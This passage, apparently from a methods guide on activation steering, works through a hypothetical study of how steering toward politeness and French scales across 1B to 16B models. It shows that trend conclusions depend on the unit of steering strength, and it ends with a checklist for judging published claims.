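For every model, the report should give the residual norm and feature norm at the layers used, along with the measurement details described earlier. It should also give the raw coefficients, the full dose-response curves (including strengths at which steering failed), the unsteered scores, the side measures and the number of outputs that changed. Another researcher can then redraw the curves in any unit, match the models on a different side measure and repeat the trend test.

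### A worked study

Suppose a team steers a series of models towards two behaviours, politeness and answering in French. It starts with the three models from the earlier example, which have 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters and residual norms of 50, 100 and 200. On the selection items, 0.2 is the highest relative strength that keeps the text fluent in all three models. At that strength, steering increases the log-odds of politeness on held-out items by 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.

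These three values lie exactly on a falling line, so the formula gives a margin of zero, which makes the decline look certain. Three points can line up by chance, so the team adds models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

| | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual norm | 50 | 70 | 100 | 140 | 200 |
| Feature norm, both behaviours | 6 | 11 | 18 | 31 | 54 |
| Added loss at c = 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
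| Effect on politeness at c = 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Effect on French at c = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Random vectors have almost no effect in any model, and subtracting the steering vectors reverses their effects. Up to a relative strength of about 0.3, the effects are proportional to strength and the added loss is proportional to its square, so the team can calculate the effects at other strengths in this range. In the 16B model, a relative strength of 0.2 adds a vector of length 40 and has an effect of 0.8 on politeness. A vector of length 10 therefore has an effect of 0.2, and a vector of one feature norm, which is 54 units long, has an effect of 0.8 × 54/40 = 1.08. In the 1B model, halving the added loss from 0.08 to 0.04 means dividing the strength by √2, so the effect on politeness falls from 1.0 to 0.71.

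For French at c = 0.2, the trend test runs as follows. The x values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 2, and the squared distances from the mean add up to 10. The slope is

(−2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 1.2 + 1 × 2.4 + 2 × 3.2) / 10 = 7.4 / 10 = 0.74

The points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the margin is 3.18 × 0.32/√10 ≈ 0.33. The interval runs from 0.41 to 1.07.

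**French, where the units agree**

| Held equal | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B | Slope per doubling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of 10 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| Relative strength of 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 3.20 | 0.74 (0.41 to 1.07) |
| One feature norm | 0.24 | 0.47 | 1.08 | 2.66 | 4.32 | 1.03 (0.43 to 1.64) |
| Added loss of 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 0.76 (0.37 to 1.15) |

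The team can claim that steering towards French has a larger effect in the larger models of this series, and that the choice of unit did not produce the rise. It cannot give a single figure for the rise, because between 1 and 16 billion parameters the effect doubles at a fixed length, grows eightfold at a fixed relative strength and grows eighteenfold at one feature norm. The team also cannot say that size itself is the cause, since the larger models might have trained on more French text.

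**Politeness, where the units disagree**

| Held equal | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B | Slope per doubling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of 10 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.18 (−0.29 to −0.06) |
| Relative strength of 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.80 | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.14) |
| One feature norm | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.30) |
| Added loss of 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.19) |

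The same experiment shows a significant decline with one unit, a significant rise with another, and no trend with the other two. The team should therefore state what it held equal in each claim. It can say that adding one natural contrast has a larger effect in larger models, and that adding a vector of fixed length has a smaller effect, as normalisation would lead us to expect. It can't say that models become easier or harder to make polite as they grow.

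The flat lines don't show that politeness is independent of size either. Suppose the team decided beforehand that a slope of 0.1 per doubling in either direction would matter, which adds up to 0.4 over the series, nearly half of the average effect. At equal relative strength, the 90% interval for the slope is −0.12 to 0.10, which extends slightly below −0.1. The team therefore detected no trend in that unit but couldn't quite rule out one that matters.

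### A checklist for published claims

- Does the study state the length of the change relative to both the residual norm and the feature norm, or give enough data to work them out?
- Did every model receive strengths on both sides of its best one, at several depths?
- Did the researchers choose the layer and strength on different items from those they report?
- How many outputs changed in the models that showed no effect?
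- Do several random vectors fail to produce the effect, and does the reversed vector undo it while the text stays fluent?
- If the study matched models by an effect, could that effect have absorbed the trend, and does the study report the strengths it needed?
- Does the interval for the slope treat models as the sample?
- If the claim is that there is no trend, what is the smallest slope that the data rule out?
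- Does the trend keep its direction in all three units?
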